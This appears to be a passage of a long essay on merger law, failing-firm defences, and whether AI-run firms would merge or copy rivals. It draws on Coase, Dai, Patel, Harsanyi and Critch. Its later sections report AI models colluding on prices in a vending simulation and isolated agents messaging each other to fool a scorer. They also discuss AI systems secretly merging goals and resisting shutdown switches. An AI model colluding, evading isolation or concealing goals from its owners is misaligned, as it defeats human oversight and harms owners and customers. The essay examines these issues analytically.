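The test covers only competition in particular markets, which is just part of the power in the table of exits. Two giant companies in unrelated businesses can often merge legally, even though one board would then direct both companies' lobbyists. Writing for VoxEU, Cowgill and colleagues suggest that merger guidelines could take lobbying power into account. This would fill a gap, but officials could use it against companies that lobby for policies they dislike.

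The FTC and the Justice Department still use their 2023 merger guidelines, which do not bind the courts. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced in February 2025 that he would keep them for stability, and the Justice Department followed, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reports that FTC lawyers also use them for deals involving artificial intelligence.

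Enforcement has changed even though the guidelines remain in place. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) describes faster reviews and a greater willingness to accept behavioural remedies, in which the merged company makes promises about its conduct instead of selling part of its business. The FTC used such a remedy in 2018, when it let the defence company Northrop Grumman buy Orbital ATK, a maker of rocket motors, on condition that it kept supplying motors to its competitors. Such a promise can protect customers, but the resources stay under one owner and officials must monitor the company for years.

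The agencies also have less information than they wanted. In February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down a longer notification form, and for now companies can use the older one, according to McDermott's *US M&A activity*.

State governments can enforce the Clayton Act too. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had left two asphalt company mergers to the states concerned, which made the companies sell some of their plants, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General* (2026). States also challenged Paramount Skydance's planned $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery but settled the case, according to Law360's *Monthly Merger Review Snapshot*.

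### Firms that would fail anyway

The failing-firm defence lets companies complete a merger that would otherwise be illegal if the target would soon leave the market anyway. The Supreme Court accepted it in *International Shoe v. FTC* in 1930. Under the 2023 guidelines, the companies must show three things:

- The target probably can't pay its debts now or in the near future. Falling sales or losses are not enough, as Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) explains.
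- It has little or no prospect of reorganizing successfully in bankruptcy.
- It has searched in good faith for another buyer that would keep its assets in the market and do less harm to competition, and has not found one.

In the earlier example of the indebted manufacturer, the defence would fail because the creditors could reorganize the business and keep it running, at a value of $10 billion, instead of selling it to the rival for $11.5 billion. Even if reorganization were impossible, an investment fund's offer of $8 billion would probably rule out the defence, because under the guidelines any offer above liquidation value, here $6 billion, counts as a reasonable alternative. The creditors, who are owed $11 billion, would then recover $3 billion less than from a sale to the rival, and would in effect bear the cost of keeping the two businesses separate under competition law.

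The defence assumes that closure would harm competition, shareholders and local communities more than a merger would, the reverse of the idea that a firm's death is good for competition. A purchase by a large rival usually raises the concentration index more than a closure does, so the index alone would not support this assumption. But the index does not measure the loss of factories or hospital beds that customers still need.

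A recent hospital case shows how the search for another buyer works. Fairfield Medical Center, a struggling hospital in Ohio, began looking for a buyer in 2024. In November 2025 it announced a deal with OhioHealth, a local competitor with 16 hospitals. The FTC objected that the deal could raise costs and reduce the quality of care, and questioned how widely Fairfield had searched. Fairfield then searched again, received several offers and dropped OhioHealth. In September 2026 Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area, announced it was acquiring Fairfield.

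Ferguson and another commissioner, Mark Meador, used the case to warn that "financial distress is not a blank check." They expect a seller to approach a full range of buyers, give them enough time and equal information, negotiate in good faith, and seriously consider offers that raise no competition concerns.

No court ruled on the Fairfield deal, so it sets no binding precedent, but it shows that officials can sometimes save a failing business without giving it to its main competitor. The second search was risky because Fairfield, which had an operating loss of more than $37 million in 2025, might have run out of money before it found another buyer. The judge who blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit could not supply another buyer before the airline went bankrupt.

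### The version that survives

The argument is more convincing if it relies on competition instead of death:

1. Large firms gain power over markets and politics.
2. Most of them eventually fall behind competitors, whether or not they exit.
3. As they fall behind, they lose market power, and officials have less reason to seek their favour.
4. Therefore a single firm's power usually fades, provided that competitors can enter, grow and stay independent.

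This version fits Hannah's giants, most of which declined, though over decades. It does not cover the wealth of shareholders who sold in time, and it applies only to individual firms. The largest firms as a group can keep or increase their share of the economy while individual members change, as they did in the United States over the past century.

The condition about competitors is the weakest part, because firms can try to influence the officials who enforce it. Mihir Mehta, Suraj Srinivasan and Wanli Zhao (2020) found in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* that American companies received more favourable merger reviews when their representatives in Congress sat on the committees that oversee the competition agencies.

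## Whether AI-run organizations could combine more cheaply

Mergers between human-run firms are expensive partly because people leave and shared routines break down. If AI systems did most of the managing and the work, these costs might fall sharply, and some writers expect AI-run firms to grow far larger than any company today. No large AI-run organization exists yet, so this forecast is untested. It also has a weakness, because whatever makes an AI-run firm easy to absorb also makes it easy to copy, and a company that can copy a rival has less reason to buy it.

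### What AI systems run today

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which the company and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, let a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. According to the follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), employees talked the AI into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. The Decoder reports that newer models made a profit in the second phase and the trial expanded to New York and London, but the AI still made legal errors and people could still manipulate it.

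One AI agent (a system that carries out a series of tasks by itself) ran a similar kiosk at The Wall Street Journal, and another acted as its chief executive. According to Futurism, the kiosk started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

Andon Labs also created Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year and must handle failed deliveries, hostile suppliers and refund requests. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Claude's score was about 13 percent of that.

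In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude models, in charge. Luna received $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. It chooses the stock, sets prices, hires staff and plans their shifts. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

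After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had a little over $60,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The AI had cost about $20,000 to run. These figures imply that Luna spent about $60,000. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and adding the AI bill would leave only about $2,500 for stock and the wages of three employees. Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some of the costs separately, so the true loss is probably larger than the drop of almost $40,000 in the shop's balance.

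Luna has been a lenient manager. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after losing track of the attendance policy it had written, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. It approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close for lack of staff, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

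People still hold the legal power at Andon Market. Andon Labs owns the business and formally employs the staff, and people there reviewed and carried out the dismissal, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

An AI-run café in Stockholm has had similar trouble. On most days it makes fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

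The San Francisco start-up Skyfall AI has come closest to testing an acquisition. In July 2026 it was looking to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and have its AI agents gradually take over pricing, marketing, customer support and finance, Gizmodo reported. By November its system, Steve-001, was running three small businesses that Skyfall had bought (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). One had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 percent, another's was still 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. These figures come from Skyfall and cover only revenue, so they don't show whether the businesses earn more after paying for the AI. A human owner still approves the most important decisions.

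The consultancy BCG wrote in 2025 that no true AI-only firm existed, and trials since then have not produced a large one. BCG also noted that no country treats an AI system as a legal person, so an AI cannot lead a company or sign a binding contract. It expects human founders to take on those responsibilities for the foreseeable future.

### Why AI-run firms might grow very large

The economist Ronald Coase explained in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist. To buy a service on the market, someone has to find a supplier, agree on a price and write a contract. A company avoids some of this work by employing people who follow instructions. But it becomes harder to run as it grows, and its managers make more mistakes. In Coase's account, a firm therefore expands until organizing one more task inside costs as much as buying it from outside.

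The computer engineer Wei Dai applied similar reasoning to AI in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Dai argued that the cost of coordinating employees rises faster than their number, because they have aims of their own, keep information to themselves and need supervision. A company whose workers were all AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can) serving the same person would avoid most of these costs, so it could keep the advantages of size without the usual disadvantages.

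One advantage Dai listed comes from combining monopolies in different industries. Suppose that a manufacturer sells machines through a retailer, neither has any competitors, and production costs nothing. At a price of *p*, customers buy 12 − *p* machines. The manufacturer does best by charging the retailer 6 per machine, and the retailer then does best by charging customers 9. They sell 3 machines and earn 27 between them. As a single company, they would charge customers 6, sell 6 machines and earn 36.

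Suppose merging two companies would be worth 9, before any added management costs, and would lower prices for customers. If managing the combined company costs an extra 12, the two will stay separate. If AI managers could do it for an extra 2, they would merge.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the essayist Gwern Branwen asked why the best companies don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answered that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. Restaurant chains are a partial exception. They can open hundreds of nearly identical outlets because the work in an outlet is fairly easy to teach, but they have no similar way to reproduce the managers who decide what to sell and where to open.

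In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagined companies that could copy their managers too. He developed the essay with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He calls it speculative and is only 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

In Patel's sketch, a company pays once to train an outstanding AI engineer and can then run a million copies, paying only for the computing power they use. It can also copy its chief executive or a whole team that works well together. A human chief executive sees a large company mainly through summaries and reports, whereas copies of an AI chief executive could review every product and answer every customer.

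The copies could also share what they learn. A central model would create specialized versions of itself and later take in their knowledge, so a lesson from one office would reach all the others. Patel calls this merging, but it happens within one company. Two companies with differently built models might not be able to combine them this way.

Patel then asks why such a company would pay another firm's profit margin when it could reproduce that firm's abilities itself. Drawing on Coase, he argues that companies would probably become much larger because AI would make them much cheaper to coordinate internally.

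Judging by today's trials, copies of an AI-run business would not be cheap to run. Luna's AI bill was about as large as Andon Market's revenue, and a hundred copies of the shop would lose roughly a hundred times as much money. This may change quickly, since BCG estimates that the cost of using AI models falls about tenfold a year.

### Buying a rival or copying it

An invented example shows how cheaper copying affects mergers. A company wants to buy a rival's business in a region where the company does not yet sell. The business would be worth 100 to the company, and the rival's owners want 60 for it. The company could instead build a copy of the business and take the rival's customers.

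| | Human-run firms | AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the business to the buyer | 100 | 100 |
| Price | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of integration | 30 | 5 |
| **Net gain from buying** | **10** | **35** |
| Cost of copying | 120 | 10 |
| **Net gain from copying** | **−20** | **90** |

For human-run firms, only buying is profitable, because copying would require the company to recruit and train a whole organization and wait for it to develop working routines. For AI-run firms, cheaper integration raises the gain from buying from 10 to 35, which is the effect that forecasts of consolidation emphasize, but the gain from copying is 90.

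Copying is better if it costs less than the purchase price plus integration. That total is 90 for the human-run firms and 65 for the AI-run ones. Integration would therefore have to become much cheaper than copying for AI to lead to more mergers. There is no obvious reason to expect this, since both involve moving models and data between computers.

If the winner expands by copying itself rather than buying its rival, the rival loses its customers and closes. The market ends up just as concentrated as after a purchase, but the rival is liquidated and its owners do not receive the 60. On these numbers, most AI-run firms would close and be replaced by copies of the winner rather than merge.

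The failed firm's know-how could still survive. When a human-run company closes, its routines disappear as its staff leave, but an AI-run company may have stored much of what it learned in its models and records. A liquidator could sell those files, or even sell copies to several buyers.

### When the rival responds

The rival's owners may accept much less than 60 once they know that the company can copy their business for 10. Since integration would cost another 5, the company would pay at most 5 for the business. If liquidating the rival's remaining assets would bring only 3, both sides gain from a sale at 4, but if it would bring 8, the owners will liquidate. Cheap copying can therefore still lead to acquisitions, at prices close to scrap value.

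A rival may also survive and compete with the copy. In a standard economic model, *n* equally efficient firms each earn 400/(*n* + 1)² in a market that would be worth 100 to a single firm:

| Number of firms | Profit of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 6 | 8 |

Copying now nets 34 (44 − 10), less than the 35 from buying at 60. Owners who refuse to sell would earn 44, so they should accept any higher offer. Buying at 50 would net the company 45.

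The two sides end up with a combined 95 after a purchase and 79 after a copy. Of the extra 16, about 11 comes from avoiding competition and 5 from integration costing less than copying. Most of the reason to merge is therefore the loss of competition that merger control is supposed to prevent.

Companies can also avoid competition without merging, by agreeing on prices. Andon Labs tested this by having Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and letting them email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Human cartels often break down this way. If AI systems became better at keeping such agreements, the owners of companies run by AI could get much of the benefit of a merger while the companies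 stayed formally independent.

Everything so far assumes that only one company can make the copy. If anyone can make one for 10, newcomers will keep entering until there are five firms, because the fifth still earns 11 and a sixth would earn only 8. A company that had paid 60 for its rival, plus 5 for integration, would then earn 11 and lose 54 on the deal, so buying competitors makes little sense if new ones can appear within a week.

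Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs argue in *Transformative AI and Firms* that a founder who builds a huge company alone with AI workers will probably face competition from others who can build the same structure just as cheaply. An AI-run firm can take over a market only if it can copy itself and outsiders cannot copy it. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper came out, though OpenAI did not support the work.

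### What a copy lacks

Companies own many things that others cannot easily copy. Patel expects data and intellectual property to matter more once labour is cheap. He writes that General Motors could hire as many of Tesla's engineers as it liked, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data behind it.

Licences, such as a bank's permission to take deposits, and long-term contracts with customers are also hard to reproduce. BCG says trust is too, since people may doubt that a newly created AI insurer will pay their claims. A copy also needs its own computing power, which will become more expensive if many firms want to run copies at once.

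In the example, buying at 60 is better than copying whenever a copy would earn less than 45. If 60 of the business's 100 in value depended on a licence that the rival would not share, a copy would earn at most 40 and net 30, compared with 35 from buying. So a bank or a drug company might still be worth buying when an advertising agency was not.

Skyfall looked for businesses that already had paying customers, while Andon Market had to find its own and mostly failed. This is weak evidence that customers are one thing AI-run firms cannot yet get on their own, because it compares online businesses with a physical shop and the sample is tiny.

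Chatterji and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that very capable AI could work out competitors' secrets. They also distinguish knowledge that people have but can't explain, which is hard to pass on, from the machine equivalent, which is stored in a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and can move easily between machines. A thief could copy those weights as easily as their owner could. Consolidation may therefore depend more on how well AI-run firms can keep their models secret than on how smoothly they can merge.

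Integration may not be cheap either. During a website update at one of Skyfall's businesses, one agent kept assigning a task to a second, which kept sending it back. One of them lacked the access it needed. The system later changed its rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. Two companies whose agents had different access rights and decision-making rules would probably have many problems like this. The buyer could avoid them by replacing the target's agents with copies of its own, but it might then lose what made the target worth buying.

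### Limits on size

Even a company that could absorb or copy every rival would need some way to tell whether its plans worked. Gwern argued that planning inside a company has to be checked by an outside test, which in a market economy is profit and loss. Managers can judge a plan quickly but may use the wrong measure, while bankruptcy is a slower test whose result can't be changed by persuasion.

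Luna's records show why an internal measure may not be enough. In July 2026 an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as "no issue". The shop's bank balance showed that it was losing money, but anyone who relied on that log would have thought it was doing fine.

A company that buys parts from others can check its costs against their prices. If it takes over every supplier, it loses that comparison. Patel suggests that a giant AI firm could make its departments compete and give more money and computing power to those that perform best. But the company would still have to choose how to measure performance and set the prices its departments charge each other.

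Profit also becomes a poorer test of how well a firm is run as competitors disappear, because a badly run monopoly can still make money. For this reason, Patel does not think a single firm running the whole economy is inevitable. But the argument implies no particular limit on size, and a very large firm with plenty of cash could make bad plans for decades before the losses stopped it.

Copies may also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a company owns 100 shops, and every year each manager has a 5 percent chance of adopting a ruinous policy. With 100 different managers, about five shops fail in a typical year. If copies of one AI manage all the shops and always make the same choice, in 95 years out of 100 no shop fails, and in the other five they all do. The average loss is the same, but a company that can survive losing five shops a year may not survive losing a hundred at once.

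Real copies would see different information in each shop, so their mistakes would not match perfectly. Still, the AI in Anthropic's office gave goods away in 2025 and Luna gave time off to everyone who asked in 2026, and both ran on Claude models. The similarity may be a coincidence or a trait of the models that every copy would share. A trick that fools one copy is also likely to fool the others. A company could protect itself by using several different models, but sharing lessons between them would be harder.

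Merger control restricts firms that grow by buying other companies much more than firms that grow by copying themselves. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers acquisitions, so it doesn't apply when a company opens a copy of itself in a new market. Other American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but generally allows it to win one with a better product. Strict merger control could therefore push AI-run firms towards copying, and more of their rivals would close instead of finding a buyer.

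Owners can also refuse to sell, however cheap integration becomes. A founder who holds most of the votes can turn down any offer, and the AI managers have no legal right to overrule her. Patel expects the knowledge gap between managers and owners to widen, because an AI chief executive would know nearly everything about the company while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. Shareholders who cannot judge whether a merger is in their interest may reject good mergers as well as bad ones.

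### Why AI could make firms smaller

Coase noted that an invention can reduce the cost of using markets as well as the cost of running a company. If the telephone reduced the cost of dealing with outside suppliers more than the cost of managing branch offices, he wrote, firms would become smaller. Suppose processing payroll costs a company 10 in-house and 12 through an outside supplier, including the cost of finding and checking the supplier. If AI cuts these costs to 4 and 5, the work stays in-house, but if it cuts them to 4 and 3, the work moves out and the company shrinks. Patel's essay deals mainly with the cost of doing work in-house.

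Earlier computers seem to have had a similar effect. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?* (1994) that the average size of American firms fell after investment in information technology. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents acting for buyers and sellers could greatly reduce the cost of market transactions. Chatterji and colleagues point out that firms have often avoided outside contractors to protect their secrets. If AI made secrets impossible to keep anyway, firms would have less to lose from outsourcing.

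Beraja and Talamàs (2026), in *The Value of Organizational Learning Technologies*, also reach a result that runs against consolidation. Firms normally take years to become productive and to find out whether their business idea is any good. Beraja and Talamàs model what would happen if AI made young firms as productive as mature ones and screened out the failures before they opened. Total output would be multiplied by

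(*y* × *ℓ*)^(1 − *ν*)

Here *y* is the size of mature workplaces and *ℓ* is their expected lifespan, both relative to the average, and *ν* measures how much more a firm produces when it adds workers. In American data, workplaces more than 46 years old are about three times as large as the average and last about seven times as long. With *ν* at 0.75, a standard value in earlier research, the result is (3 × 7)^0.25, or about 2.1, so output would roughly double.

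About three-quarters of that gain comes from having more firms, because each one survives longer. The model holds the total workforce fixed, so the average firm would have fewer workers.

The disagreement with Dai is about the value of *ν*. At 0.75, a firm that doubles its workforce produces only 68 percent more, so many firms together produce more than one firm with the same total workforce. Beraja and Talamàs keep that value unchanged when AI arrives. Dai's argument implies that AI would push it towards 1, where doubling the workforce doubles output and nothing in the model stops the best firm from taking over. No AI-run business has grown enough to show how its costs change with size, so neither view has been tested.

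AI seems to have made it easier to start a company. Helena Gagern, who runs a fund for European start-ups, described one that already had a drug in animal testing but no employees, according to The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026). The founder of another company said it had done 18 months' worth of software development in three months. People still direct these companies, so they are not fully AI-run.

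China has more than 7 million one-person companies that use AI agents in place of staff, and more than half of them earn less than $1,000 a month, according to *Бизнес берут в свои руки* in the Russian outlet Kommersant. Yuri Ammosov of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology told Kommersant that once yearly revenue passes about 10 million roubles, human workers again become cheaper than AI agents.

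Having many small firms would not prevent concentration. In the United States, concentration rose over the past century even as the number of corporations multiplied. Many of the new firms also rent their AI from a few suppliers that can cut off their access, as Anthropic largely did to Windsurf.

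## Whose aims survive when AI-run organizations combine

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer's owners set the aims of the combined business. The target's plans continue only if they suit those owners. Sellers who take shares keep a vote, but a small stake rarely lets them decide anything. Digital's shareholders, for example, received roughly 9 percent of Compaq.

Some writers on AI expect a different kind of merger, in which two AI systems agree on a successor that pursues both sides' goals. Today's systems cannot merge this way, so the case for it is theoretical.

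### A successor that serves both sides

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began with two ordinary companies that could gain by cooperating. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses from managers and staff pursuing their own interests.

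Two AI systems could build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and assets. Each would have to check the new system only once, while it was being built. Dai thought this would be much easier than checking what program an existing AI was running. He concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), and readers raised several objections, including that neither side may be able to verify the other's goals. A neural network may have no separate part that holds its goals, and a system could reveal only the code that makes a good impression. Dai replied that the two sides would need only to isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes, and that systems built to make this easy would outcompete the rest because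 they could merge. The second claim assumes that the advantage of merging outweighs any disadvantages of such a design.

The successor also has to be trustworthy. The two sides could build it at a site they both monitor, transfer their assets gradually, and shut down the old systems at the end. These steps would limit cheating during the handover, but neither side can test in advance how the successor will behave once it controls everything.

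The hardest problem may be dividing the gains. Suppose a price war would cost each of two companies $1 billion, and company A would win it nine times out of ten. Both would save money by drawing lots at the same odds and giving the winner both businesses. But if A lost the draw and the businesses were worth much more than $1 billion, A would do better to start the price war anyway. Dai thought that enforcing deals was usually a bigger obstacle than agreeing on them, and expected AI to make enforcement easier. Even if he is right, the two sides still need to agree on the odds, which set each side's expected share of the gains, and each has a reason to overstate its strength.

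The economist Robin Hanson doubted that AIs would coordinate so much better than people, and pointed out that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Skyfall's two agents kept passing the same task back and forth, even though they worked for the same business.

### The weighted sum

John Harsanyi, another economist, showed in 1955 when a joint objective has to be a weighted sum. Suppose that two parties agree on how likely every outcome is and judge a risky plan by its average score. Suppose also that the joint decision-maker judges plans in the same way and always prefers a plan that both parties prefer. It must then maximize

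*w* × (A's score) + (1 − *w*) × (B's score)

where *w* is A's weight, between 0 and 1.

For example, one AI system, A, runs a drug company for profit, and another, B, runs one to treat as many patients as possible. They build a successor that can follow one of three plans:

| Plan | A's score | B's score | Weighted sum at 0.5 and 0.5 | Weighted sum at 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue only profit | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
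| Divide the resources | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Treat as many patients as possible | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

With equal weights, the successor divides the resources between the two goals. With a weight of 0.8 on profit and 0.2 on B's goal, it puts all the resources into profit. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights, so the parties have to bargain over them. They also have to agree on a scale for the scores, because doubling all of B's scores has much the same effect as giving B more weight.

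### When the parties disagree about the future

The weights in Harsanyi's formula stay fixed, which works only if the parties share the same beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out which policies are efficient when their beliefs differ. A policy is efficient if no change would make one party better off without making the other worse off, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Under such a policy, the successor multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what then happened.

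Suppose A and B start with equal weights and disagree about an election. A gives a certain result a probability of 0.8, and B gives it 0.2. If that result occurs, A's new weight is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and B's is 0.2. If it doesn't occur, B has 0.8 and A has 0.2.

The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. But here a correct forecast also gives a party more influence over the successor's aims.

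If the election doesn't affect the scores in the table, the successor will pursue only profit after one result and only patients after the other. Both parties would agree to this, as people agree to a bet, because each thinks it has an 80 percent chance of getting 10. That gives an average of 8, while dividing the resources would give each party 7. Critch proved, with a similar example in which a robot divides a cake between two people, that no policy with fixed weights can do as well for both.

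The loser of such a bet may have made a good forecast, since events with a probability of 0.2 happen one time in five. Losses also accumulate, so if three events with the same odds all went A's way, A would have more than 98 percent of the weight. A party that gave an event no chance would lose all its weight if the event happened, and could never win it back.

A change in weights doesn't always change the plan. If each party scored the other's favourite plan at −10 instead of 0, the bet would be worth only 6 to each. The successor would divide the resources whatever the election result, because even at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the profit plan would score 6 and the division would score 7. Parties that badly want to avoid ending up with nothing can therefore get some protection, but only if the successor's scores reflect how strongly they feel about it.

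Human companies can already make similar bets. The Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations*, which governs mergers in the state where many large American companies are incorporated, lets the terms of a merger depend on later events if the agreement clearly sets out how. A buyer who doubts that a drug will win approval can promise the sellers more money if it does. But such a payment normally leaves the buyer in control, whereas Critch's rule changes the goals themselves.

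### Merging to survive

An organization close to failure would probably start with a small weight, because it has little to offer and a poor alternative. Suppose B gets 0.1 and A gets 0.9. With fixed weights, the successor would pursue only profit, and B's goal would get nothing.

Under Critch's rule, B's weight falls to less than 0.03 if A's predicted election result occurs, and rises to about 0.31 if it doesn't. The higher weight is just enough for the successor to divide the resources, which gives B a score of 7. B sees an 80 percent chance of this, so it values the merger at 5.6. The concession lowers A's expected score only from 10 to 9.4, because A thinks its prediction is unlikely to fail. A weak party can therefore get a real promise at little expected loss to the stronger party if the promise depends on something the stronger party doesn't expect. If the stronger party is right,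 the successor in practice ignores the weak party's goal, though the goal keeps a small weight.

Efficiency alone does not protect the weak party. Critch notes that a policy that serves one side and ignores the other is also efficient, and that his theorem does not account for what each side could get without a deal. The theorem also assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In a real negotiation, each side could gain by exaggerating its alternatives or misstating its forecasts. If B knows that A has better data, B should revise its own forecast first, or accept a smaller weight in return for seeing the data.

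### Whose consent a sale needs

Any of these deals would still have to go through company law if the AI systems ran legal companies. In a standard Delaware merger, people have to approve the deal at several points:

1. The board of each company approves the merger agreement and declares it advisable.
2. Each company gives its shareholders at least 20 days' notice of a vote.
3. Holders of a majority of all voting shares approve it. If owners of only 60 of 100 shares take part, the deal still needs 51 votes.
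4. The companies file the agreement or a certificate with the state, and the merger takes effect.

The buyer's shareholders often have no vote. The surviving company can skip a shareholder vote if the merger leaves its charter and existing shares unchanged and adds no more than 20 percent to its share count. A buyer can also avoid a vote at a listed target if enough of the target's shareholders have already sold their shares to the buyer. Competition authorities can challenge the deal in court, and a bank or insurer may need its regulator's approval.

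The merger agreement may let either board cancel the merger until it takes effect, even after shareholders have voted for it. This could be the last simple way for a board to back out if it has second thoughts about an AI successor.

Delaware also requires every director to be "a natural person", according to Delaware Code's *Board of directors*. When shareholders must vote on a merger, the board cannot delegate its own approval to a committee of directors. An AI system can find a partner, negotiate the price and draft the agreement, but people have to approve the merger.

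*Bots as Corporate Directors?* (Heminway, 2026) reviews Zhaoyi Li's argument that an AI agent could serve effectively in a decision-making role like a human director's. Li proposes AI systems as independent directors with votes because they have no friends in management and no careers to protect (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). In a merger, their independence would be doubtful if both companies' AI directors, or the managers they supervised, ran on the same model.

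### When AI systems negotiate

Human approval may mean little if directors understand a deal only through the AI that negotiated it. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It does not mention AI systems, so it is unclear whether directors who followed an AI's advice directly would be protected too.

Few boards have formal arrangements for using AI. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom* cites a Nasdaq study from May 2026 in which 10 percent of respondents said they used AI in board work and 46 percent were exploring, testing or planning it. Only 8 percent of directors and executives said their board had an approved tool, although by some accounts about two-thirds of directors use AI in their role. Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026) advises British directors that their duties have not changed and that boards should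 keep the final decision on how their companies use AI.

Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, expects AI to narrow the information gap between boards and executives, because directors will be able to analyse and question more of what they receive. Patel expected the gap between AI managers and outside shareholders to widen. Both could happen, since directors can see company records that shareholders never see. But a board's AI is a useful check only if it is independent of the managers' AI. If the same model wrote the merger proposal and the board's summary of it, both might omit the same problem.

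An AI negotiator could also have a conflict of interest. Digital's executives stood to receive severance, and shareholders could read the amounts before they voted. An AI system has no use for severance, but if it pursues a goal of its own, it may favour a deal that preserves that goal. Delaware's conflict rules cover directors, officers and controlling shareholders, but not AI systems.

Shareholders might never see the goals of the combined company's AI. The law requires a merger agreement to state such things as changes to the company's charter and what each share becomes, but not the AI's goals. Shareholders could approve a fair price without knowing that the two companies' AI systems had also agreed on how much weight the successor would give to each system's goals.

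### Coordination without a merger

Two AI systems might be able to combine their aims without a legal merger. In Dai's alternative to building a successor, each system changes itself to pursue the same combined goal, and a trusted third party checks that both have done so. The companies would keep separate shares, boards and bank accounts. Changing a company's software is normally a management decision, so shareholders might have no vote and competition authorities might receive no notice.

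A secret agreement to keep prices high would be riskier for the systems than a merger. Competition law forbids such agreements, so no court would enforce one, and either company's owners could replace their system the next day. The agreement would last only as long as each system could check on the other and nobody outside noticed.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can coordinate without permission. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test in July. This is weak evidence about organizations, because the agents came from one developer and many shared the aim of fooling the same automated scorer. They also had no owners with competing interests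 and no assets to divide.

An off switch could make both kinds of combination harder. Dai argued in 2019 that an AI that lets a person shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with an AI that doesn't allow this or that answers to different people. Two companies could give each group of owners a switch for their joint successor. But if either group could shut the successor down alone, it could threaten to do so whenever it wanted a larger share. If both groups had to agree to a shutdown, neither could stop the successor by itself.

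Dai saw this as a problem for safety methods, since systems that could not merge might lose to systems that could. The same obstacle is useful to owners who want to keep control. Hanson had argued that people should want AIs to keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their goals would not need laws for that purpose. Such AIs would still need laws to hold property and sign contracts with everyone else, at least while companies remain legal persons and AI systems do not.

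### Shut down, bought or merged

An AI-run organization could end in three ways, each with a different effect on its owners' aims and on the goals of the AI that ran it.

| Ending | Owners' aims | The AI system's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Owners pursue them elsewhere with any money left after debts | End, unless someone buys the model and keeps it running with the same goals |
| Bought | The buyer's owners take over; the sellers have cash or a minority vote | Continue only if the buyer keeps the system and leaves its goals alone |
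| Merged by agreement | Continue only as far as the AI's goals reflected them | Continue with an agreed weight, which later events can shrink |

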